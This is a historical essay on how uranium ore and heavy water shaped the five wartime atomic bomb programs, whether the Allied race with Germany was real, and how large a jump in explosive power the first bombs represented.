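By 1940, most of the world's rich uranium ore had come from one mine in the Belgian Congo, and one factory in Norway made nearly all the heavy water. To keep these materials from rival programs, the Allies bought up the ore, blew up the factory's equipment, bombed the factory, and sank a ferry carrying its heavy water. These efforts hurt some programs, but shortages of material did not decide which country built the bomb first.

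### Where the ore was

Before the war, mining companies wanted uranium ore mainly for the radium in it. The uranium had few uses, and thousands of tons of it piled up in the Congo and Belgium as waste, according to Physics Today's *The overlooked achievements of Charles Pecher and Edgar Sengier*. Four districts mattered:

- Shinkolobwe, in the Belgian Congo, had by far the richest ore. The ore that the Manhattan Project bought from there averaged about 65 percent uranium oxide.
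- Great Bear Lake, in northern Canada, had ore of about 1 percent. The mining company, Eldorado, had enough in stock for five years and closed the mine in June 1940.
- Joachimsthal, in Czechoslovakia, was thought to be Europe's largest deposit. Germany acquired it in 1938 along with the Czech border regions, as Big Think notes.
- The Colorado Plateau had ore of about 0.25 percent, which American companies mined for vanadium, a metal used to harden steel.

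By January 1947 the Manhattan Project had obtained about 9,300 metric tons of uranium oxide. About 6,300 tons came from the Congo, 1,200 from Colorado and 1,000 from Canada. The rest was captured in Europe or bought on the market. The oxide cost about $28 million, less than 2 percent of the project's budget.

### Sengier's warehouse

Edgar Sengier ran Union Minière, the Belgian company that owned the Shinkolobwe uranium mine. He learned from British and French offers that his uranium had become valuable. In 1940 he shipped about 1,200 tons of ore, half of the mine's stock, to a warehouse on Staten Island, New York.

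According to the National Park Service, Sengier tried to sell the ore to the American government but at first got nowhere, and it sat in the warehouse for about two years. That is hard to reconcile with Big Think's claim that the United States encouraged him to send it. In September 1942 Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan Project came to Sengier's office to ask whether his company could supply uranium. Sengier told him that the ore was already in New York and that he could have it immediately.

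Uranium makes up about 85 percent of the oxide by weight, so at the usual Congo grade the warehouse held:

1,200 × 0.65 × 0.85 ≈ 660 tons of uranium

Ord estimates that the American plutonium program used about 500 tons. The true figure may be higher, since *A note on German uranium stores* (Reed, 2019) gives 255 tons for a full load of one Hanford reactor, and Hanford had three. Either way, one warehouse could have supplied most of the program's needs.

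The stock was a great convenience, but the Americans could probably have managed without it. Gosling writes that in 1942 they expected to need only 150 tons of ore through mid-1944 and already had enough. Canada shipped them about 14 tons of oxide a month from May 1942, in time for Fermi's reactor that December. From December 1942 to May 1943, Union Minière sent another 410 tons of ore a month from the Congo. A submarine sank one shipment and an accident destroyed another, but ore still arrived faster than the refineries could process it. The first Hanford reactor did not need its fuel until September 1944.

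American uranium purchases caused more trouble for Britain than for any enemy. The British let the Americans take 18 tons of Canadian uranium oxide set aside for Tube Alloys. They then learned that American orders would keep the reopened Eldorado mine busy until the end of 1944, leaving nothing for the reactor group in Montreal. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 settled the matter.

### Germany's unused ore

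Germany had far more uranium than the Uranverein could use, even by the lower of two figures. According to Big Think, Germany captured 3,500 tons of Congolese ore in Belgium in May 1940. Company records that the Allies seized in 1944 showed that more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium had gone to Germany. The first figure may refer to raw ore and the second to processed compounds.

German industry turned very little of this into metal. Popp and colleagues give a total of 13.7 tons for the whole war. Fermi's first reactor in Chicago contained 5.6 tons of metal and 36 tons of oxide. A year later, the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge held about 100 tons of metal, about seven times Germany's entire wartime output.

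Uranium for a reactor must be extremely pure, because traces of elements such as gadolinium absorb neutrons. In April 1942 Arthur Compton asked the St. Louis chemical company Mallinckrodt to purify uranium with ether, a method that chemists had used only in the laboratory and that could easily cause an explosion. By July the company was making a ton of purified oxide a day, six days a week. In a month it purified more uranium than Germany made into metal during the entire war.

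In April 1945 the Alsos Mission, an American scientific intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies, learned that much of the Belgian uranium was still in storage at Stassfurt, in central Germany. The town lay in the future Soviet zone, so the unit spent ten days hauling away some 900 tons of ore and compounds. In all, Alsos captured material in Europe equivalent to 436 tons of oxide, or about 370 tons of uranium. That was 27 times as much as the Germans had made into metal.

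The holdings of the five programs differed enormously:

| Program | Uranium | Heavy water |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,200 tons of rich ore in New York from 1940; about 100 tons of metal in the Oak Ridge reactor by late 1943 | About 30 tons made by the end of 1945, a third of it in Canada |
| Britain | 18 tons of Canadian oxide, passed to the Americans | 185 kg, brought from France |
| Germany | More than 1,000 tons of refined uranium from Belgium; 13.7 tons of metal made during the war | About 1.4 tons in the last pile |
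| Soviet Union | 20 kg at Laboratory No. 2 in 1943; less than a ton from North America | Hardly any |
| Japan | At most a ton | Not used |

### The Soviet and Japanese shortages

Kurchatov wanted 100 tons of uranium and had almost none. In March 1943 the United States sent the Soviet Union 680 kilograms under Lend-Lease, its program of aid to allies, because Groves feared that a refusal would reveal the American bomb project. A New York dealer also arranged the sale of 230 kilograms of uranium oxide, with the government's permission.

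In 1945 Soviet teams also searched Germany for uranium, and they found some that Alsos had missed. According to Ord, Kurchatov said that this uranium let him start his first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. This is the best evidence that a lack of ore held any program back, because it comes from the man who had to find the uranium and concerns a reactor that his group was otherwise able to design.

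But the shortage was partly a result of the project's low priority. The Soviet government made no large effort to mine uranium until after Hiroshima. A year is therefore a fair estimate of the time Kurchatov gained from the German ore in 1945, but it is a poor guide to how fast he could have gone if Stalin had started looking for ore in 1943.

Japan was shorter still, and Germany tried to help. In May 1945 the German submarine U-234 surrendered to the Americans while carrying 560 kilograms of uranium oxide to Japan. The Japanese had officially asked for it as a catalyst for making butanol, an industrial alcohol. If they wanted it for a bomb, it would not have gone far, because it held very little uranium-235:

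560 × 0.85 × 0.0072 ≈ 3.4 kilograms

The Hiroshima bomb held about 51 kilograms of uranium-235. Japan also had no working method of enrichment, so even a full cargo ship of ore would not have produced a bomb by August. According to John Lansdale, the Manhattan Project's former head of security, the submarine's uranium ended up at Oak Ridge.

### Vemork and the French cans

Heavy water was easier to cut off than ore because one plant made nearly all of it. The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro ran electric current through water at Vemork, near the town of Rjukan, to make hydrogen for fertilizer. The current splits ordinary water more readily than heavy water, so heavy water builds up in what remains. Waltham (1998) calculates in *An Early History of Heavy Water* that producing one liter of water with a heavy water concentration of just 10 percent takes 2,700 liters of ordinary water and 320 megawatt-hours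 of electricity. Norsk Hydro could afford this because it was already using the electricity to make hydrogen. By 1935 it was selling nearly pure heavy water at a tenth of the American price.

Early in 1940 French intelligence learned that Germany wanted Norway's stock of heavy water and a regular supply. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris wanted heavy water for a reactor, so in March the French sent Lieutenant Jacques Allier to Norway. He came back with all 185 kilograms, in 26 cans, and a prior claim on the plant's future output. To mislead German agents he booked himself on two flights, one to Scotland and one to Amsterdam. German aircraft forced the Amsterdam flight to land in Hamburg, but Allier and the cans were on the flight to Scotland.

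Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 and France in May. The French scientists hid the cans of heavy water in a prison cell for condemned men, then took them to Bordeaux and on to Britain by coal ship. The heavy water went to Halban's reactor group at Cambridge.

The British physicist Patrick Blackett later wrote that, without the war, France would have achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, but the limited supply of heavy water makes this doubtful. In 1941 Halban's group estimated that a reactor needed 3 to 6 tons of it. Norsk Hydro's plant at Vemork was then making about 10 kilograms a month, and at that rate even 3 tons would have taken more than 20 years. France would have had to persuade the company to increase production many times over.

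Germany captured Vemork without its stock of heavy water, so it too depended on how fast the plant could produce more. Heisenberg wanted 5 to 10 tons. Harteck developed a better process, which Popp and colleagues say eventually raised output to 180 kilograms a month. At that rate, 5 tons would have taken a little over two years.

### What the sabotage achieved

On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the plant and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water. The Germans had the plant running again within months. American bombers attacked it on 16 November, and the Germans then decided to abandon production and move the remaining heavy water to Germany. On 20 February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinn. Norwegian civilians died in both the bombing and the sinking.

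These attacks may well have prevented Germany from building a working reactor. Its last pile, at Haigerloch, contained about 1.4 tons of heavy water, and the scientists thought they needed a pile 50 percent larger. That meant another 700 kilograms of heavy water, or four months of production at Vemork's best rate. Germany had enough uranium. The larger pile would have needed about 1,000 uranium cubes, and Reed counts 1,064 German cubes, weighing about 2.5 tons in all, though only 664 of them were at Haigerloch.

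Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been very far from a bomb. The first American heavy-water reactor used 6.3 tons of heavy water and was far too weak to produce enough plutonium for one. At its peak output, Vemork would have needed about three years to make that much heavy water. The saboteurs therefore did not prevent a German bomb, although nobody in London or Washington could have known this in 1943.

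A shortage of heavy water could hold back only Germany, which depended on it because its graphite contained too much boron, as Park and colleagues found. The Americans had good graphite but also made heavy water, which the Manhattan District's *The P-9 Project* describes as "insurance".

The Americans got heavy water from four plants. One was at Trail, in British Columbia, where a smelting company made hydrogen for fertilizer much as Norsk Hydro did. Its heavy water output grew from 35 pounds a month in June 1943 to 1,000 pounds in December 1944, according to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021). The other three, at ammunition works in West Virginia, Indiana and Alabama, had no cheap hydrogen, so they distilled ordinary water with spare steam, at roughly five times Trail's cost per pound. Leaks kept their average output below half of the planned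 4,800 pounds a month.

Even so, construction of all three plants began early in 1943, and they delivered their first finished heavy water a year later. In February 1944, the month the ferry sank, they made more than a ton. By the end of 1945 North America had produced about 30 tons, more than 20 times the amount in Germany's last pile.

A country could therefore make heavy water without Norwegian hydropower if it was willing to pay. Popp and colleagues think Germany could have built several plants at its own power stations, though bombers could have reached them. The three American distillation plants cost about $15 million to build, or 37 million marks at the 1940 exchange rate, nearly four times the German budget for all uranium research. Vemork was such a good target because the Uranverein had no money for a second source.

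### The Combined Development Trust

By 1944 Groves had enough ore for the war and was thinking about the postwar period. In June the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy uranium and thorium, another possible source of nuclear fuel. Its purpose was to control the world market, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). Groves paid for the ore from a special account that was not subject to the usual audits, and he had put $37.5 million into it by the end of 1947.

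The Trust most wanted the Shinkolobwe mine, but it was closed and flooded. Sengier said reopening it would take 18 to 20 months. In September 1944 the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak (1944), sent the American ambassador in London the terms of an agreement. Union Minière would deliver ore containing 3.44 million pounds of oxide, about 1,560 metric tons. The two governments would have first refusal on all uranium from the Congo until the contract was complete and for ten years afterward. Belgium also promised not to use its own uranium for energy without their consent.

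Because the mine was flooded, the agreement could have little effect on the war. It was an attempt to keep other countries from getting the bomb in the 1950s. It did not secure Britain's supply in the short run. According to State Department records, the Combined Policy Committee noted that using the Trust's ore in American weapons would leave Britain with no reserve.

Groves reported on the results in December 1945, in a letter to the committee's chairman. He estimated that the countries working with the Trust controlled 97 percent of output from the countries then producing uranium. Their share was much smaller for poorer ores:

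| Type of deposit | Share under the Trust's control | Main deposits outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Countries already producing | 97% | Not named |
| Large, lower-grade deposits ready for early development | 60% | Sweden |
| Large, low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35% | Russia and Argentina |

In the same letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) conceded that the Trust could never control all of the world's uranium. But he called Russian resources "far inferior" and thought that the Soviet Union probably could not exploit them unless it completely disregarded the cost. His assessment of the geology was reasonable, but he misjudged Stalin, who did disregard the cost. Groves also did not mention Czechoslovakia or eastern Germany, which the Red Army had reached that spring. The Soviet program soon had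 a huge workforce mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, the same amount Kurchatov had asked for in 1943. The United States had obtained nearly 80 times as much uranium by January 1947. A monopoly would have been hard to keep because the Trust would have had to stop a determined country from getting even 100 tons.

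American experience in Colorado should also have been a warning, because it showed that ore with a quarter of a percent of uranium was usable. The Manhattan Project extracted about 1,200 tons of uranium oxide from waste left by vanadium companies. It paid around $1,800 per ton of uranium in that oxide, compared with $3,300 for uranium from the Congo. The price was low partly because the vanadium business had already paid for the mining. Other governments were also beginning to see what their deposits were worth. According to State Department minutes, Groves told the Combined Policy Committee about a worldwide trend toward nationalizing uranium.

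In 1948 Groves still argued in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, the skills and the number of scientists to come close to repeating the Manhattan Project, but the Soviets tested a plutonium bomb in August 1949.

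## The five programs compared, and how real the race was

When the war ended in August 1945, only the United States had a working reactor or a uranium enrichment plant. Yet for much of the war, American leaders thought they might be losing a race with Germany.

### The programs in August 1945

| | United States | Britain | Germany | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | $1.89 billion to the end of 1945 | About £430,000 a year on research in 1943 | About 10 million marks in all | Under $80,000 for Kyoto in 1942–43; Army total unknown | 4 million rubles for Laboratory No. 2 in 1944 |
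| **Share of national output** | 0.4% in 1944 | Under 0.01% a year | About 0.002% a year | Unknown | Under 0.01% in 1944 |
| **Peak staff** | 125,310 | About 54 at Berkeley and Los Alamos, plus the Montreal group | A few hundred at most | Perhaps 30 | 1,000 or fewer |
| **Largest plant** | K-25, which cost $512 million | None | None; the last pile held 1.5 tons of uranium | None; a five-meter separation column | None; a laboratory cyclotron |
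| **Fissile material made** | About 70 kg of enriched uranium, and plutonium for three bombs | None in quantity | None in quantity | None | Traces of plutonium |
| **Furthest technical step** | Two bombs used in war | Designs for a diffusion plant | A pile that multiplied neutrons but could not sustain a chain reaction | Separation runs that enriched nothing | Early work on a plutonium reactor |

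The shares of national output spent on the programs outside the United States are rough estimates. Figures from Popp and colleagues put the German economy of 1940 at about 44 percent of the size of the American one. If American output was about $100 billion, Germany's was about 110 billion marks. The uranium project cost less than 2 million marks in an average year. The British and Soviet shares rest on even cruder figures, but they would have to be 40 times as large to match the American share.

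At 2.5 marks to the dollar, Germany spent $4 million, and the United States spent nearly 500 times as much:

$1,890 million ÷ $4 million ≈ 470

Popp and colleagues also say that a sum of nearly $8 million was about equal to the whole German investment, which would cut the ratio to about 240. They do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the exchange rate understates what a mark could buy in Germany, since they also judge that 2 billion marks burdened the German economy about as much as $2 billion burdened the American one. Counting a mark as equal to a dollar on that basis gives a ratio of about 190. The exact ratio depends a good deal on the method, but even a tenth of the American budget would have been nearly 50 times German spending converted at the 1940 exchange rate.

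### Testing the explanations

Historians and participants have offered at least six reasons why only the United States built a bomb during the war, but some of them apply just as well to other countries.

| Possible reason | United States | Britain | Germany | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound early calculation | Yes, from Britain | Yes | No | Only in part, at Kyoto | Yes |
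| Refugee scientists | Many | Many | Drove them out | No | Few |
| Sites safe from bombing | Yes | Yes, in Canada | No | Until 1944 | Yes, in the east |
| Leaders expected a bomb in time for the war | Yes | In 1941, but not by 1943 | No | No | No |
| Industry to spare | Yes | No | Some | No | No |
| Government committed to building plants | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A good calculation was probably necessary, since no country built plants without one, but it was not enough, since Britain and the Soviet Union both had one and built no plants. Refugees greatly improved the physics in Britain and America, but they could not provide the steel Britain needed. Vulnerability to bombing would have been a serious problem for a German or Japanese plant, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union built none, since it had a vast interior beyond the reach of German bombers.

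The other three reasons do separate the United States from everyone else. Political commitment fits every case but explains little, because a government's commitment to building plants is itself most of what needs explaining. It does help show that someone had to ask the government for that commitment. According to Walker, Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend in 1942 that the government employ 120,000 men on the work.

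The expected length of the war is a better explanation, though this explanation depends on industry. In December 1942 the American project's governing committee saw a good chance of producing bombs by the first half of 1945, but only if the project had the highest priority for materials and labor. Without that priority, it warned in the National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), delays might make it inadvisable to continue the project for use in the war. American leaders could expect a bomb in time because they were able to put the project ahead of other work.

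Spare industrial capacity is the best single explanation for the differences between the five programs, although it explains Germany's less well than the others. Germany spent enough on the V-2 to have paid for a much larger uranium project, so money was not the only obstacle.

Comparing five programs cannot establish why the United States succeeded. No other country did, so any feature found only in the American program will seem to explain the success, even if it had nothing to do with it. The programs also affected one another. The United States took its decisive calculation from Britain. Britain gave up the idea of its own wartime plant partly because it could join the American project, so its program can't be treated simply as a failure. The Soviet Union learned from both countries through its spies, and its leaders could wait to see whether the American bomb worked. Only Germany and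 Japan were more or less independent cases, and each lacked so many of the requirements that nobody can tell which one mattered most.

### One serious competitor

Five governments paid for research on an atomic bomb, but only the United States tried to produce enough fissile material for a weapon. By that standard, it had no serious competitor.

The German scientists did not know they were supposed to be in a race. Wellerstein (2013) notes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that the scientists expected the Allies to want to buy their reactor research after the war.

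German intelligence had picked up a few hints of the American program. Heisenberg recalled that a contact in Switzerland had reported a new American heavy water plant, and that an official had asked him in 1944 about a rumor that the Americans were threatening Dresden with a uranium bomb. Early in 1945, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told the White House about questions Germany had sent to an agent the FBI secretly controlled. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans made heavy water and how their laboratories protected workers from neutrons. They asked nothing about enrichment and apparently did not know that huge graphite reactors were already running at Hanford.

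### What American leaders believed

The December 1942 report shows how different the position looked from Washington. Bush's committee thought it highly improbable that Germany would have a bomb in 1943, but entirely possible that it was six months or a year ahead. The members hoped American resources would overcome this lead if the race lasted long enough, so they welcomed every technical obstacle that both sides would face. They did not think Japan was a comparable competitor, and they admitted that all these comparisons were "nearly pure speculation".

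Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants within two weeks. Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for Groves, later said the project "was built on fear" of an enemy bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. Walker finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have spent so much without the German project and credible reports about it. He argues that without that threat there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945.

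Walker is probably right about the date. But the committee also had a reason to continue that did not depend on Germany. It wrote that even if the war ended first, the United States would have to be among the nations with atomic power, especially if power plants could also produce explosives. That was a reason to develop atomic energy eventually, but it would hardly have justified building several kinds of plant at once before anyone knew which would work. Fear of Germany explains that haste much better.

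### What the Allies learned about Germany

The British had begun watching German physicists in April 1940. According to Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), the MAUD Committee listed the scientists a German bomb project would need, and the British then searched German journals and university course lists for them. Peierls read the journals for the first few years of the war and saw no sign of a crash program. Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays published in Germany during the war, many by the people who would have had to lead such a program.

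Other evidence was more worrying. The British knew that Germany had captured a large stock of uranium in Belgium and was increasing heavy water production in Norway, but they could not find any link between the scientists, the materials and an industrial effort.

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that Churchill's government knew for well over a year that Germany would have no bomb, and that the Americans learned this only at the very end of 1943. The article cites decoded German messages, which revealed rockets, submarines and jet aircraft but nothing about atomic weapons. That absence gave good grounds to doubt that Germany would have a bomb, but "knew" is too strong. A well-kept secret would also have been missing from the messages, and by Houghton's account the British kept looking for a German industrial effort until the end of the war.

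American officials also heard the opposite. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr reached the United States in December 1943 and told Furman about a 1941 visit from Heisenberg. Bohr later wrote that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Houghton assumes that Bohr told Furman the same thing.

Even direct evidence of German ignorance was hard to trust. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Furman about a paper on uranium-238 that two of Heisenberg's co-workers had just published openly. The paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that they might be feigning ignorance.

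### The Alsos mission

Groves took control of atomic intelligence in 1943 and sent the first Alsos team to Italy that December. Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, commanded the mission. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists, became its scientific chief in May 1944. He had not worked on the Manhattan Project, so he could not reveal anything about it if the Germans captured him.

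Pash entered Paris with the first Allied troops on 25 August 1944 and found Joliot-Curie, who thought the Germans had made little progress. Goudsmit gave this little weight because Joliot-Curie did not know what was happening inside Germany.

The breakthrough came at Strasbourg, where the Germans had set up a university with several nuclear physicists on its staff. Pash arrived on 25 November and found some of them the next day in a hospital, dressed as medical workers. They told him almost nothing, but they had left behind letters and papers full of professional gossip. Goudsmit could see from these that, as late as August 1944, Germany had separated no significant amount of uranium-235 and was still far from a chain reaction. He judged that the Germans had got about as far as the Americans had by 1940, and later joked that the United States might have spent more on Alsos than Germany had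 spent on uranium.

Bush, who was in France, accepted the finding at once. When General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, asked whether the Allies should speed up their attack to forestall a German bomb, Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another two years if he needed them. Groves was more guarded, writing in March 1945 that the papers tended to confirm that the Germans were "now behind us".

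Groves's intelligence staff had also sent Moe Berg, an American agent, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich in December 1944. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb, but he did not use it. The lecture was about an unrelated branch of theory, and Heisenberg said at dinner that Germany had almost certainly lost the war.

### Why the work went on

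Military History Now says that the American project was too far along to stop by the end of 1943. The spending figures make this doubtful. The Army had spent $361 million by then, and it went on to spend more than $1.5 billion in 1944 and 1945:

($939 million + $610 million) ÷ $1,910 million ≈ 81 percent

About a third of the Manhattan Project's money was still unspent at the end of 1944, after the Strasbourg papers had shown that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Many contracts would have been costly to cancel, and the plants were nearly finished, but the government could have saved a large sum by stopping then.

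Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined out of fear of a German bomb. He left the project and sailed home on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled his shock when Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat asked himself why other scientists who had joined because of Germany did not leave. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

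The United States had no reason to fear losing a race to Japan. American intelligence made little effort to investigate Japan's program, because officials thought the country lacked the uranium, the industry and the number of atomic physicists needed to build a bomb. According to CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan could not make one, yet few people there questioned whether to continue the work.

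By 1945 the project had other purposes. Groves wrote in his April *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb should help win the war sooner and save American lives, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. After Strasbourg the Army gave Alsos more staff and equipment, and Houghton argues that the mission's main task became keeping German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands.

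### Whether the race was a mistake

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argues that the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project made a mistake with lasting consequences. They believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany had decided against a large program by June 1942. He thinks that without their advocacy and labor, the United States would not have spent 0.4 percent of its output on a bomb, and nuclear weapons might have arrived as much as a decade later. Stalin would have been dead by then, and countries might have found it easier to agree on controls.

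Belfield finds the same pattern in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty for the United States. He concludes that a country should make sure it has a rival before it starts to race.

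Still, American leaders could not safely assume there was no race. In 1942 they knew that Germany had started early and was collecting heavy water. They could not know what Speer had decided in June, and he could have changed his mind. If they ignored a real German project, Hitler might have had the only atomic bombs in the world, whereas racing against one that did not exist would have wasted what turned out to be about nine days of war spending. Belfield largely accepts this argument and grants that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew.

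This reply leaves out Belfield's main concern, the longer-term danger of bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner. The reply is still convincing for 1942, but it grows weaker during 1944 and no longer applies to Germany after Strasbourg.

Belfield's advice to check for a rival also points to a real failure in the American program. Groves took charge of atomic intelligence only in 1943, after Roosevelt had approved the full-scale plants, and Alsos did not reach Strasbourg until most of the money had been spent. An earlier and larger intelligence effort would have cost very little compared with the project itself. It might not have stopped the project, though, since Bush and Groves knew by the end of 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb, and they carried on.

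## Whether the investment set the size of the jump or only its date

Almost any budget large enough to produce an atomic bomb would have produced a weapon thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The $1.89 billion the United States spent determined when the first bomb arrived and how many followed. The argument starts from physics and can be checked against the cheaper bomb programs of the 1950s and 1960s.

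### The gap between chemical and nuclear energy

Paul Christiano (2018), in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, argues that physics offers a short list of kinds of potential energy, with a huge gap in density between the chemical and the nuclear kinds. Chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, while fission draws on the much stronger forces inside the nucleus. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, lists the energy in a kilogram of various materials, including these:

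| Material | Kind of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Gasoline | Chemical | 44 |
| Compressed hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
| Tritium | Radioactive decay | 584,000 |
| Uranium | Fission | 80,600,000 |

The poorest nuclear source in the table holds more than 4,000 times as much energy as the richest chemical one. Chemists could have kept improving explosives indefinitely without making one that fell between the two. TNT does not hold much energy for a chemical, but it makes a good explosive because it releases that energy very quickly.

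The gap does not guarantee a powerful first bomb, because early versions of a technology often waste most of its potential. Grace gives the example of jet-powered cars, which at first beat piston-engined cars only narrowly. The first atomic bomb might likewise have split so few of its nuclei that it did no better than TNT.

Grace attributes the size of the jump to critical mass. A designer could weaken a bomb by using less fissile material or holding it together less firmly, but either change also makes it harder to start a chain reaction at all. Christiano similarly argues that making a nuclear weapon weaker or less reliable does not make it cheaper. Grace concludes that even if people had known about fission for centuries and spent a little on it each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then suddenly had powerful ones.

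### How weak a first bomb could have been

A reader of Grace's article objected that weak nuclear explosions are possible. A bomb made with plutonium from an ordinary power reactor could fizzle, exploding with a force of less than 1,000 tons of TNT. The United States later built the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon with a yield of about 10 tons.

The objection is right about total yield but much weaker on yield per kilogram, which the relative effectiveness factor measures. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was roughly 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. It also came from years of work on making warheads smaller, so it is a poor guide to what a beginner would have built.

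A fizzle is a better test. If the Nagasaki bomb had produced 1 percent of its actual yield, it would have exploded with the force of 210 tons of TNT, and its factor would have been:

0.01 × 21,000 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45

That is still about 24 times the factor of hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive of the time. To do no better than its own weight of TNT, the bomb would have had to fall to about 0.02 percent of its yield:

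4.67 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 0.0002

A failure that complete was possible, for example if the detonators had not fired together. But the result would have been a dud rather than a modest new explosive to improve on over the following decades, and the designers would have tried again.

### Whether the builders skipped a demonstration device

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts argued in 2022 that the way the Americans ran the project also made the jump larger. He finds that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use, and calls the atomic bomb the clearest exception he knows. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret, with very little fissile material. Korzekwa thinks these pressures made its scientists solve many practical problems before they had tested the basic principle. With more time and material, they would probably have found it easier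 to build at least one test device first, most likely one useless as a weapon.

A reader replied that the hardest part was getting the fissile material, and that a country with enough for a weak device also had enough for a powerful one, so it gained nothing by building the weak one. Korzekwa answered that he was thinking of a different device, which would probably have had a similar yield but been much larger and heavier, perhaps too big for an aircraft.

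The extra weight would have had to be enormous to remove the jump. A device with the yield of the Nagasaki bomb would match hexanitrobenzene only if it weighed as much as a large warship:

21,000 ÷ 1.85 ≈ 11,000 tons

The reader also pointed out that the Hiroshima bomb was itself the crude, heavy and inefficient version. It weighed about 4.4 tons and, by Ord's figure, exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons of TNT, or about 3,000 times its own weight. Korzekwa conceded that this was a fair point. He added that the bomb contained something like a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which gave its designers a strong reason to get it right the first time.

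Korzekwa is probably right that scarcity and haste changed the order of the work, but they had less effect on the size of the jump. If a clumsy demonstration device had come first and split the 2,500-fold increase into two equal steps, each step would still have multiplied the power of explosives about 50 times.

The project cheaply demonstrated the chain reaction, in Fermi's reactor, and the critical mass. No one could cheaply demonstrate the explosion itself, because even the smallest explosion needed most of the material required for a bomb.

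### Seven thousand years of progress

AI Impacts expresses the jump as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation. The researchers work out how fast a technology was improving before the jump, calculate how long that trend would have taken to produce the same gain, and subtract the time that actually passed.

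Gunpowder had a factor of about 0.5, and hexanitrobenzene, 1,142 years later, had one of 1.85. Taking natural logarithms gives the annual growth rate:

ln(1.85 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142 years ≈ 0.00115, or about 0.1 percent a year

At that rate, the time needed to reach a factor of 4,500 is:

ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) ÷ 0.00115 ≈ 6,800 years

The researchers subtracted only the three years from 1942 to 1945, which hardly changes the result. If the first bomb had come in 1955, they would have subtracted 13 years, and the jump would have shrunk by about 0.15 percent. If it had come in 2045, the jump would still have counted as roughly 6,700 years of progress.

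The same calculation shows how little a poor design would have mattered:

| Yield of a Nagasaki-type bomb | Force in tons of TNT | Relative effectiveness factor | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1945 | 21,000 | 4,500 | 6,800 |
| 10 percent | 2,100 | 450 | 4,800 |
| 1 percent | 210 | 45 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 percent | 21 | 4.5 | 800 |
| 0.04 percent | 8.6 | 1.85 | None |

AI Impacts calls a jump a large discontinuity if it is more than 100 years ahead of the earlier trend. A bomb that achieved a thousandth of its planned yield would still have passed that threshold easily.

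The figure of 7,000 years is rough, because it depends on which trend the researchers extend. Korzekwa says chemical explosives improved by 20 percent in the century before 1945. Extending that faster trend gives about 4,300 years, while a straight line from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene gives nearly four million years. Grace (2015) describes the jump more simply, saying that the power of explosives doubled less than twice in 1,100 years and then more than eleven times at once.

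The measure is also of little use for judging the effect of the investment, because explosives had improved so slowly that an atomic bomb would have looked like thousands of years of progress in almost any century. A ten-year delay would have mattered a great deal to the governments of the 1940s and 1950s, but it is too small to notice on this scale.

### The speed of the explosion and the speed of invention

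It took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to the bombing of Hiroshima. The reaction inside an atomic bomb is over in about a millionth of a second, which can make the technology's arrival seem more sudden than it was.

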